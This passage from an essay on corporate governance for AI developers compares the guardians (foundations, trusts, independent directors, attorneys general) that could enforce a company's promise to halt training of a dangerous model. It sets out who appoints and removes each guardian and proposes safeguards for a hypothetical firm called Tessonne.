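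It would probably have been undesirable for a guardian to keep Faber regardless of his results. Danone had missed its targets under him, and it kept its mission after removing him. A guardian that protects a particular manager is also accountable for that manager's mistakes.

A stop obligation changes the argument, because a chief executive who halts a model is carrying out the company's promise. Tessonne's founders could require the guardian's consent before anyone dismissed the chief executive in the six months after a halt. The managers could still replace a poor chief executive at other times. This rule would work only in an SAS, because in an SA the guardian would need enough votes to replace the board.

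### Who guards the guardians

A guardian that nobody can remove may neglect its task, pursue a different one or give in, while a guardian that investors can remove may be afraid to do it. The arrangements answer this problem in different ways:

| Guardian | Who chooses its members | Who can remove or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Danish foundation | Usually the existing board, under the charter | The Danish Business Authority |
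| *Fonds de pérennité* | The founders at first, then as the fund's statutes provide | The prefect and the courts |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Other independent directors | One another; since 2025 the parent has claimed the power to limit their terms |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its existing directors | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The company and large stockholders in court; a supermajority of stockholders |

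Only the public supervisors have no financial interest in letting a model go ahead. OpenAI has two, both attorneys general, because it began as a charity. In principle, they could intervene if the Foundation's committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, and OpenAI's executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, the means or the political influence to do this well. The Hershey case shows that an elected official may also step in for reasons unrelated to the charity's purpose.

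No public body supervises Anthropic's Trust in this way. *Amoral Drift* notes that the stockholders who can enforce the Trust might sue trustees for harming the company, but presumably not for allowing profitable but unsafe work. The people most likely to want a halt, such as outside safety researchers and the public, cannot sue for one.

Tessonne's founders could give the right to sue the guardian to a body that gains nothing from the model, such as a university or a safety institute. They could also require the guardian to publish its reasons whenever it allowed training to continue past the threshold. The guardian would need money that the company could not cut off, since Ben & Jerry's directors complained that Unilever had withheld their pay during the 2022 dispute. The guardian would also need at least one member who could understand the test results without the managers' help.
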